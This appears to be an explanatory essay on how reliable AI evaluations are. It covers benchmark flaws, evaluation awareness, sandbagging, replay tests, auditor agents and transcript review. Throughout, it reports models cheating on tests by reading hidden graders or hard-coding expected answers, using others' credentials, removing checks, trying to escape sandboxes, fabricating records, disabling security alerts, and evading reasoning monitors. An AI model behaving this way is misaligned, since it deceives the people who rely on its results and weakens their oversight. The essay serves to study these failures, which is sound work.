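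In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for behavior that wasn't in the problem description. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three faults.

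These faults lower scores. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

Some models had information about the tasks that wasn't in the descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that wasn't specified in the description, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks make up 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the whole field had gained in six months.

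To find out how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task to get them to recall it. GPT-5 had the answers, so a second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed them. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. This shows that all three had seen some of the material in training, but not how much that raised each model's score.

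Prior exposure to the test tasks inflates a model's score, so the model can pass a reliability gate and then do worse on a company's own code, which won't be in the training data. Exposure also distorts comparisons between models when the tests are narrow. If a test requires a specific function name, a model that has seen the name in training can pass, while a model that has never seen the task fails if it writes a good solution under a different name.

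OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. Within eight months, the share of tasks solved by the best models rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

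The second audit found that some tests checked so little of what the task asked for that incomplete solutions passed. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The first audit, of SWE-bench Verified, would have missed most such tests because it covered only tasks that a model often failed.

Judging by the scores, models were passing broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means about 587 tasks solved. By the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the answer or benefited from a weak test. It may also have failed other broken tasks because of their flaws rather than a lack of ability. These errors partly cancel, but the total score doesn't show by how much.

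OpenAI uses results like these in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, and says that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. About 30% of the tasks are broken, and a developer using the score as a gate also needs to know which faults raise it and which lower it. Finding that out required engineers to read hundreds of tasks one at a time. Newly written private tasks would reduce the chance that the model had already seen them, but their tests could still be too strict or too weak.

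### Three ways to count a cheating run

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

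METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

How evaluators count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its 50% time horizon is below eight hours. If those four runs are left out, the rate is 50% and the horizon is exactly eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above eight hours.

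METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable for a customer who wants honest work, but it may understate what the model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have solved the task without it. Counting cheating as success may overstate what the model can do, because finding the expected answer in hidden source code doesn't show that the model could have written the program. With its cheating runs counted as successes, Sol passed so many long tasks that its fitted success rate didn't fall to 50% until task lengths far beyond the range METR can measure.

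Leaving out the runs where Sol cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Two are far above 16 hours, the point at which it stops trusting its tasks, and so is the upper end of the interval around the third. None of the rules can show what Sol would have done if it had been unable to cheat, so METR would have to repair the tasks and run them again to find out. It also thinks the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so another laboratory might get a different rate.

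How to score a run in which the model cheats depends on what the score will be used to decide. For a company that wants working software, each cheating run is a failure, and an automatic grader that doesn't detect the cheating inflates the score. But if the decision depends on the model's hacking ability, a model that breaks into its own test has shown some of that skill, and counting the run as a failure would deflate the score.

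METR concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of existing ones. OpenAI had supplied those scores, and it had the right to approve METR's post because the post drew on confidential information. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

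Discarding runs does less harm when a developer wants only the best result. In its tests of AI research, Anthropic found Mythos Preview cheating in two new ways. In one task, the model moved its computation into a part of the program that the timer didn't cover. In another, it found the data the grader used and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic removed the runs with problems like these and had people check the top-scoring ones. A single run without cheating can show that a model is able to reach a given level, whereas METR needed to know how often Sol succeeds.

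A lower cheating rate in the next model wouldn't prove that its score was accurate. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI could detect such behaviour. If a later model seemed to misbehave much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

### Models that look weaker than they are

In April, Anthropic disclosed that it had found oversights late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview. These had put the company at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and overestimating how reliably it could monitor a model by reading its reasoning. Underestimating capabilities could let a dangerous model pass a release check, and overconfidence in monitoring would weaken a safeguard that the company might rely on after the model's release.

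The system card describes one error that could have lowered scores. Some models could take in a million *tokens* (the units of text that models process), but a bug in the test software limited them to 200,000. On a long task, a model might lose access to its earlier work, much as Sol did in the ARC-AGI-3 harness. Anthropic repeated the tests for Opus 4.6 and updated its scores. It says the corrections didn't change its earlier conclusions, but they could have, because a low score alone doesn't show whether the model or the test software was the limiting factor.

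Time limits can also make a score understate what a model can do. An outside group gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. The model found four, work that the testers estimated would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. Opus 4.6 found two. The tests left Mythos Preview too little time to run many experiments, so Anthropic treats the result as a lower limit on its ability. The model's failure to find the fifth insight is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't have done so with more time.

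Outside testers often have little time to test a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. Its author, miclchen, used an AI system for the research and checked only some of the entries. According to the list, AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6 before its release, and METR had three weeks with GPT-5. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken too long. Giving no assessment was more useful than running a hurried test that found no danger, because a developer could have cited that result as evidence of safety.

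To draw out Mythos Preview's full ability in biological tests, Anthropic gave it specialised tools, studied its failures and rewrote the prompts to address them. It also tested a version without safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't be mistaken for a lack of knowledge, and reported the highest score from several versions of the model. In a reliability test, reporting the highest score would be misleading, because a customer gets only one version and can't choose its best run.

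Testing a model a second way can show whether the first test missed much of its ability. In one Anthropic trial, biologists used Mythos Preview to write a difficult laboratory protocol, and experts counted the errors that would have made it fail. The average was 4.3 errors out of a possible 18. When the model worked alone as an agent with more tools, the average was 4.0. Both averages were well above Anthropic's threshold for a notable result, which was fewer than 1.8 errors. Their similarity suggests that the biologists weren't holding the model back much, although both methods could have missed the same ability.

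Better harnesses may also reveal more ability later. Anthropic asked 18 people about Mythos Preview's strengths and limits. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance it could after three more months of work on the harness. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents. Still, existing tests might miss this kind of ability, which is the reason for a safety margin.

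*Deliberate underperformance*, often called sandbagging, is harder to correct than weak elicitation because a model that fails on purpose can also fail with a better prompt. The model has to identify which tasks to fail, so the problem depends partly on evaluation awareness. A model that could complete 60% of a set of attack tasks might complete only 20% and pass a gate that requires a score below 40%. Adding more tasks would make the developer more confident in the 20% score without correcting it.

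The pattern of failures can sometimes reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose. If the model fails at random, it will miss easy tasks that weaker models can do. To look convincingly weak, it has to pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, and show the same weakness on related tests that don't look dangerous. For example, a model that finds flaws in ordinary code but misses the same kinds of flaw in a hacking test would raise suspicion. The developer can also check whether scores on dangerous tasks follow the general trend in the model's abilities. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 on most of Anthropic's automated biological tests, but worse on one about evading the screening that DNA manufacturers use. Chance or a faulty task could cause such a drop, but a developer should look for the reason before treating it as evidence that the model is less dangerous.

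thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, thinks that Mythos Preview would have had to be much more capable to hide a severe problem from so many different tests. He accepts Anthropic's general picture of the model. But he also thinks that a misaligned model could get through all of these evaluations with fairly simple strategies, if it learned them during training without anyone noticing. The variety of Anthropic's tests is therefore good evidence about Mythos Preview and weaker evidence about its successors, which may be better at giving consistent answers across tests.

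### Good engineering and two rejected papers

A test can measure one part of a job accurately and still give little evidence about the rest. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. Because the findings weren't public, the agents couldn't look them up or recall them from training. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions.

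The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Eleven collaborators had predicted beforehand how the agents would fail, and nine had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

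Reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified and the writing very hard to follow. One agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success, and concluded that no such signal could work. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have led to rejection without review.

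The agents' records show how this happened. One planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas after small tests that couldn't have shown whether the ideas worked, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviewers available to them made many of the same criticisms that the authors made later. When one of these reviewers found a basic flaw, the agents usually narrowed their claims or added caveats instead of redesigning the study.

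A benchmark that graded only the engineering would have given these agents close to full marks, which would badly overstate their ability to do research. A laboratory that relied on that score to decide whether an agent was reliable enough to work alone might give it a whole project and get back a well-tested answer to a poor question. The same score would cause a false alarm if the laboratory used it to check whether agents can automate AI research.

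The two rejections don't necessarily show the upper limit of what the agents can do. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. NeurIPS reviewing is also erratic. When the conference ran its process twice, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time. But the reviewers were confident in their scores here, and the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft either. A second test on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, produced similar failures, which makes the first harness a less likely cause. However, two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since.

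The larger uncertainty is how much open-ended research matters to AI progress. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended and how much consists of improving a known measure. If most of it is the latter, agents that are good at engineering could speed up AI development considerably while still writing papers that no conference would accept. A gate based on those rejections would then understate the danger. The developer has to decide which kind of work its threshold concerns before choosing a test.

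### When is a ranking enough?

A test with errors can still show which of two models is better if the errors affect both equally. For example, if a test wrongly rejects every correct solution to a task, every model loses the same point and the order doesn't change. Developers can often use such a ranking. But several of the problems above affect some models more than others, so they can make the ranking wrong too.

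Cheating can change how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that Sol's 11.3 hours put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If the cheating runs count as successes, Sol is far ahead of both. Prior exposure to test material can also change the ranking, because companies train their models on different data.

Comparisons also fail when the harnesses differ. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 against Sol's 7.8%, but the first figure came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had made the same comparison. With both models in the Standard harness, Astra's lead was 55 points instead of 92. Astra still led, but mismatched harnesses can also reverse the order. On Anthropic's chip-programming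 task, Mythos Preview's 399-fold speedup was well ahead of Opus 4.6's result in the same harness but slightly behind Opus 4.6's result in an experimental one.

A sound ranking is enough for some decisions. If two models cost the same and carry similar risks, the shop only needs to know which one handles refunds better. If the better one costs more, the shop also needs to know how much better it is, because the routing rule depends on the difference in their success rates.

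A ranking can also be enough for a dangerous-capability gate when someone has already judged a similar model safe. METR took this approach with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025. It had already concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves. It then judged the new model to be a "low-risk incremental improvement", with a time horizon on the expected trend. The interval around that horizon was wide, from 75 to 350 minutes, but METR didn't need a precise figure to conclude that the model was a small step from one it had already assessed. It also checked that nothing important had changed in the model's design, its training incentives or what it could access, since such a change might have created a different risk even if the score was similar.

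However, small gains add up. If each of five new models completes four percentage points more of a set of attack tasks than the one before, a developer could approve all five as minor improvements while the success rate rises from 20% to 40%. The developer should compare each model with the last one that had a full assessment, and repeat that assessment once the total gain since then reaches a preset limit.

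A ranking can't show whether the models at the top are dangerous. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes sceptics who doubted Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and caused no catastrophe when it launched. If the two models really are equally capable, a warning about one should apply to the other, but both could be dangerous. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence that they aren't, though GPT-5.5's safeguards might have prevented one, or attackers might need more time.

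Developers therefore need an absolute measure when a model is more capable than any they have assessed, or when a threshold describes a particular ability. In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5's ability to automate AI research partly by comparison, because the model's progress was on the expected trend. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could give a capable group significant help, and it could not determine that from Mythos 5 being the strongest model so far.

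The shop also needs to know the agent's absolute error rate before letting it pay invoices alone. A new agent might make half as many errors as the old one and still have an error rate above 0.86%, the point at which reviewing its work pays for itself.

Every comparison with an approved model also depends on the original approval being right. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty caused by recent disclosures of how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A new model that matched an older one on every alignment test would still have looked as safe as the older model, even though Anthropic had become less sure how safe the older model was. When a developer revises its view of a baseline model, it should also reopen the approvals that relied on that model.

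## Do models behave at work as they do in tests?

A model that can't write a working exploit will fail a hacking test whether or not it recognises the test. But a model can choose whether to stay within its permissions, and it may choose differently if it believes it is being checked. An alignment gate therefore always depends on how the model interprets its situation, whereas a capability gate does so only where the model might underperform on purpose.

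Suppose the online shop tests whether its refund agent asks a manager before refunding more than $50, and it does in all 300 cases. By the earlier arithmetic, its failure rate is probably below 1%, but only in situations like those in the test. The agent may have detected the test because every customer lived on the same street, and followed the rule for that reason. It may also fail to ask only when the manager is away and a customer threatens to go to the press, a situation that none of the 300 cases included.

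Serious failures often occur only under conditions that a short test lacks, as Anthropic learned from the incidents that followed its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the company let some staff use a model trained for long-running tasks and it failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. A model that keeps working for longer has more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before it restored limited use.

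### How do testers know that a model has noticed?

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to search a model's visible reasoning for remarks about being in a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in 2025 with two versions of one model, saved early and late in a long training run. The rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one, according to Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Some of the training meant to improve alignment also at least doubled the rate.

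That finding complicates the same project's main result, which was that special training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. OpenAI warned that the model's growing ability to recognise tests might have affected this result, so it's unclear from these figures how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

Those models are now old, and the problem has grown. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. According to thezvi, GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being evaluated, though its output did not always mention it.

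Models that reason before answering seem to be better at spotting tests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of three models on 240 prompts, half written like research material and half like ordinary requests. Although every model was told it was helping a real user, the reasoning versions showed more awareness of being tested, by 9.3 to 30.8 percentage points. They picked up on clues such as an unusually tidy specification, which the other versions explained away as plausible. A developer that improves a model's reasoning may therefore make its own alignment tests less informative.

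Testers can also ask the model whether it is being tested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, one model identified standard safety tests as tests 98.9% to 100% of the time when asked. A model that always answered yes would do just as well, so testers also need to ask about real conversations. Asking may also lead the model to consider the possibility of a test when it otherwise wouldn't.

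A model's actions sometimes show that it suspects it is being tested. In some of the tests in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models related to o3 searched the computer for traces of the grader in about a quarter to a third of runs. But the researchers could not attribute a model's actions to particular lines of its reasoning. A model may mention a test and then do what it would have done anyway. It may also notice a test and change its behaviour without writing anything about it.

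To look for signs that a model recognizes a test without saying so, researchers examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They give it many obvious tests and many ordinary requests, and find a pattern in the activations that is stronger for the tests. They can then measure that pattern in a new test.

The testers can also suppress the pattern while the model works, a technique called *steering*, and see whether its behaviour changes. If the refund agent respected its limit in 99% of cases normally and 90% with the pattern suppressed, some of its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. But any disturbance to a model's internal workings can make it behave worse, so they should also try an unrelated change of the same strength for comparison. If the rate stayed at 99% with the pattern suppressed, the shop could be somewhat reassured,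 provided the steering had removed the model's awareness of the test.

Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.6 shows why that condition matters. Steering reduced how often the model's output mentioned being in a test, but had little effect on test awareness that didn't appear in the output. Anthropic also saw some indication that the model might help with harmful misuse more often in realistic conditions than its tests suggested. However, the model may recognise suspicious requests partly by checking whether they are tests, which would make it just as cautious with a real attacker. In that case, steering would remove a useful check, and the worse behaviour it caused would not predict how the model behaves at work.

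Each of these methods can miss awareness, so a low measured rate is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed it is being tested. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and may also better understand how closely people are monitoring them.

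### When a test makes models look worse

In December 2026, OpenAI described a study of models that reasoned heavily about the test, which it calls *metagaming*. These models respected warnings more often in real work than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is in a test.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) looks at long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. It compares six models' results on a test of respecting warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test than in the Codex records, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending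 on the model, the models mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

The model's success depended more on what it thought the test was for than on whether it noticed it was being tested. It succeeded in 61.3% of runs when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its data. A model that expects planted instructions may well mistake a genuine warning for one and ignore it.

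The runs with correct guesses might have been easier in other ways, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating the correct objective raised success substantially, and stating a wrong one lowered it. This is good evidence that a model's beliefs about a test affect what it does, but it doesn't show that those beliefs explain the whole gap, because telling a model that a test is about respecting warnings also tells it how to pass.

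The researchers matched the tests with real cases only approximately, so the real warnings may have been clearer than those in the tests. The study covered just six models from one company, and its real cases were all from coding. Still, the models that did better in the test also tended to do better at work. The test was therefore useful for comparing models, even though it overstated how often they would ignore a warning. A developer using a fixed pass mark might have rejected a model that was good enough.

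Alignment tests can't be assumed to err on the safe side, since the misuse results for Opus 4.6 hinted at an error in the opposite direction. A model's behavior can also depend heavily on whether a task looks graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, to see how faulty tasks affect alignment. The model cheated on graded tasks but otherwise behaved normally. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet, but the researchers could get it to do both when they told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

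Only a test with a visible grader would have found this model's problem, but that test would have exaggerated the danger to someone having an ordinary conversation. Real work can look graded too. A coding agent, for example, often has to make its changes pass automatic checks, and a model like this might behave there as it does in a graded test.

### What a single message can't show

Many safety tests send the model one message and grade one reply. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) says that such tests essentially check whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. The result can depend on how much of a conversation that input includes. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the paper's warning that people extract harmful information through "gradual escalation", so a model that handles the first message well may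 respond badly by the fifth.

The refund agent could fail in the same way. A customer asks for $80, and the agent correctly replies that a manager has to approve it. The customer says that a manager agreed last week, then complains about the delay, and finally asks for two refunds of $40, one for each half of the order. If the agent pays both, it has in effect broken the rule, but it would have passed a test that ended after its first reply.

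Anthropic also criticises tests that count only refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score but fail to support someone in crisis or direct them to help. Developers should therefore measure how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. A refund agent that sent every customer to the manager would never exceed its limit, but it would reject every harmless request.

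Longer tests are already available. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) uses 904 scenarios that give models conflicting instructions and simulated tools, then increase the pressure over several turns. Human raters judged the scenarios realistic, which is a useful check, but a model may detect clues that people overlook. OpenAI also warns that new models may easily recognize a test environment as artificial even if the previous generation did not.

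Realism also conflicts with safety. After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access, and began real-time monitoring of the web-search tests that still need it. These precautions are sensible, but an agent that normally works online may infer from the lack of access that it is being tested.

### Fixed tests, real work and auditors

OpenAI relies on three sources of evidence about alignment, each with different weaknesses:

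| Source | Most useful for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Comparing models on known problems | New kinds of failure, and choices that change when the model recognises a test |
| Observation of training and real work | Finding out what goes wrong in real tasks | Rare failures, failures the monitors don't detect, and work that staff don't do |
| Auditor agents | Finding rare or dangerous failures before they happen at work | How often those failures would happen |

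Real work produces failures that few testers would think of. In one case at OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. But it is hard to compare models by observing them at work, because users and tasks change from one model to the next. Also, when a safeguard blocks an action, the company can't learn what the model would have done next.

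### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make a fixed test more like real work by building it from old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examines the method that OpenAI later used for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model writes the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model. Software counts known kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and searches for new kinds. After the release, the researchers repeat the count on real traffic to see how accurate the test's prediction was.

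They tested the replay on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. Tests made from prompts that had caused trouble before were right 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Across all the kinds of misbehaviour tracked, including deception, the replay was right 84% of the time.

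For GPT-5.4, however, simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as the replay, which did better in only 11 of 20 categories. The replay's advantage was clearer among categories whose rates changed substantially, where it did better in eight of 11. Those categories matter most to a gate, but a developer can't know beforehand which they will be.

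The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but tells the user it has run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live system, such as the way tools responded. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

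Tools are a bigger obstacle for agents. Suppose the earlier agent opened three files while repairing a program, and the new one wants to open a fourth. The old record doesn't contain the tool's response, so OpenAI has another model simulate it, using a snapshot of the code and the recorded tool calls. If the simulated file mentions a function that doesn't exist anywhere else in the project, the new agent may realise that the environment is artificial, so evaluation awareness can still be a problem even though the task came from a real user.

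A replay can also miss rare behaviour. The study set its limit for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of replies. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, Mythos Preview broke a rule and then tried to hide it, so a replay with that limit could easily have missed this behaviour. The main predictions also excluded business customers and Codex, so they are better evidence of how a model behaves in chat than of how it behaves at work.

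Outside evaluators could use a weaker version of the method to partly check a developer's claims without seeing its users' private conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the predictions were less accurate but still informative.

### Auditors that search for failures

A replay covers only the bad situations that happen to be in the sample, whereas an auditor tries to create new ones. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave. They change the task or its environment and use the model's response to plan the next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and trying to leave a sandbox to recover lost data. In some cases, a model made up replacement records without telling the user.

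Anthropic searches in a similar way with Petri, its open-source auditing tool. Researchers think of workplaces where an agent's failure could plausibly do harm, then test models in simulated deployments there.

Suppose an auditor tries 5,000 versions of a task and finds one in which the model uses a colleague's password in 60% of runs. Neither 60% nor one in 5,000 is the rate to expect at work. The rate at work is

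how often the situation occurs × how often the model misbehaves when it does.

If one real job in 10,000 presents that situation, the model would misuse a password in 0.006% of jobs, or three times a day in a company with 50,000 jobs a day. The auditor can estimate the 60%, but estimating the one in 10,000 requires observing real work. The 60% may also be wrong for real jobs if the model recognised the auditor's version as a test.

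According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, the results also vary with the auditors' access and resources, and don't show how often the failures occur in real use. An auditor with twice the budget may find more failures in the same model. Some auditors can rewind a conversation when the model says it is in a test and try a different approach, so the failure rate depends on whether they count the abandoned attempts.

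A developer can't conclude that a new model is safer just because auditors found fewer failures in it, since the model may instead have become better at recognising tests. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into fixed tests so that it can compare models under the same conditions. Later models may learn to recognise these tests too.

### What can a good alignment result support?

A clean result is reassuring only if the tests would have caught a misaligned model, as Redwood Research argues. Let *m* be the probability, before testing, that a model would seriously break its restrictions at work, and let *r* be the probability that the tests would reveal this. If a well-behaved model always passes, then after a clean result

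probability that the model is unsafe = *m*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *mr*).

Suppose *m*, the probability that a model is unsafe before testing, is 10%. If the tests would catch 90% of unsafe models, a clean result reduces that probability to about 1.1%. If they would catch only 20%, a clean result reduces it just to about 8.2%.

Nobody knows *r* exactly, but developers can gather evidence about it by training a model to misbehave, as Qi and colleagues did, and checking whether their usual tests catch it. This evidence is weaker if the real model is better at concealment than the deliberately bad one. Redwood Research points out that the tested model must lack the ability to evade detection, and that training must not have hidden bad behaviour without removing it. A developer that keeps training a model until it passes its alignment tests risks hiding bad behaviour in this way.

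Alignment results are most useful for comparing models and finding problems to investigate. If a new model exceeds its permissions more often than the old one in the same tests, the developer has a good reason to hold it back, but should first check whether the model misunderstood the test. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over this kind of behaviour. A good result can justify letting the model do work that closely resembles the tests, with monitoring and limits on the damage it could do, but it isn't enough to justify wide access for long, unsupervised sessions.

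For that decision, reviewers also need to know how often the model recognised it was being tested and whether suppressing that awareness changed its behaviour. They need to know how its behaviour in tests compares with its behaviour in real work, and how hard auditors tried to make it fail. They should see evidence that monitoring would catch what the tests missed. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI has tested its monitoring against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by advanced agents to evade it or switch it off.

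Apollo Research has begun an assessment at OpenAI that combines several of these kinds of evidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the four claims the assessment will examine: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

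The claims about tests and internal use depend heavily on the last claim, because evaluators can't count attempts they don't detect. That last claim is also becoming harder to defend, since GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read its reasoning in some of OpenAI's tests. If Apollo finds that this reasoning is no longer a reliable guide, a record with no detected subversion should be treated as weaker evidence.

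The shop can avoid much of this uncertainty by building the $50 limit into its payment tool, along with a cap on the total refunded for each order. It then doesn't need to know whether the agent would respect the limit outside of tests. A laboratory can build in similar limits for some of its models' work, but a model that looks after the laboratory's own computers may need access it could use to do harm. The laboratory then has to rely more on its alignment results, even though this kind of long, complicated work is the hardest to test.

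## What does reading transcripts add to the score?

Suppose the online shop wants an agent to repair its website. In one test task, the checkout charges the wrong sales tax, and a program checks the repair by placing an $80 order and seeing whether the tax comes to $6.60. In one run, the agent finds that the code rounds too early and corrects the calculation. In another, it reads the expected figure in the file that contains the check and adds a line that makes the checkout charge $6.60 in tax whenever an order totals $80. Both runs pass with the same score.

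With the added line, the website would still charge most customers the wrong tax. Someone reading the transcript would notice this quickly, because the agent never opened the tax calculation. If the agent passed 17 of 20 tasks and five of those passes were like this one, it would score 85% but have repaired only 60% of the faults. A shop that relied on the score might let the agent publish repairs without approval. After reading the transcripts, the shop would keep the approval step, move the checks to where the agent can't read them, and run the test again. It would also have to consider whether to let an agent that takes such shortcuts work on its live website.

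Reading transcripts can also show that a model is more capable than its score suggests. The model may have failed because it refused the task or because a tool broke. This matters most when the score is used for a dangerous-capability gate.

### A review, step by step

Suppose the shop runs a larger test and the agent passes 340 of 400 runs, or 85%, against a threshold of 80%. Before anyone reads a transcript, the manager writes down the decision the score alone would support, so that the shop can tell later whether reading the transcripts changed it.

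**Choosing the runs.** The reviewers draw 60 runs at random. They add 20 failures and 20 surprising successes, such as runs where the agent completed a task that every earlier model failed or finished in very few steps. They also read every run in which the agent touched payments or customer data. They can estimate how common a problem is only from the random runs, because they chose the others as likely to contain one. Reading both successes and failures keeps the corrections from being biased, since correcting a success can only lower the score and correcting a failure can only raise it.

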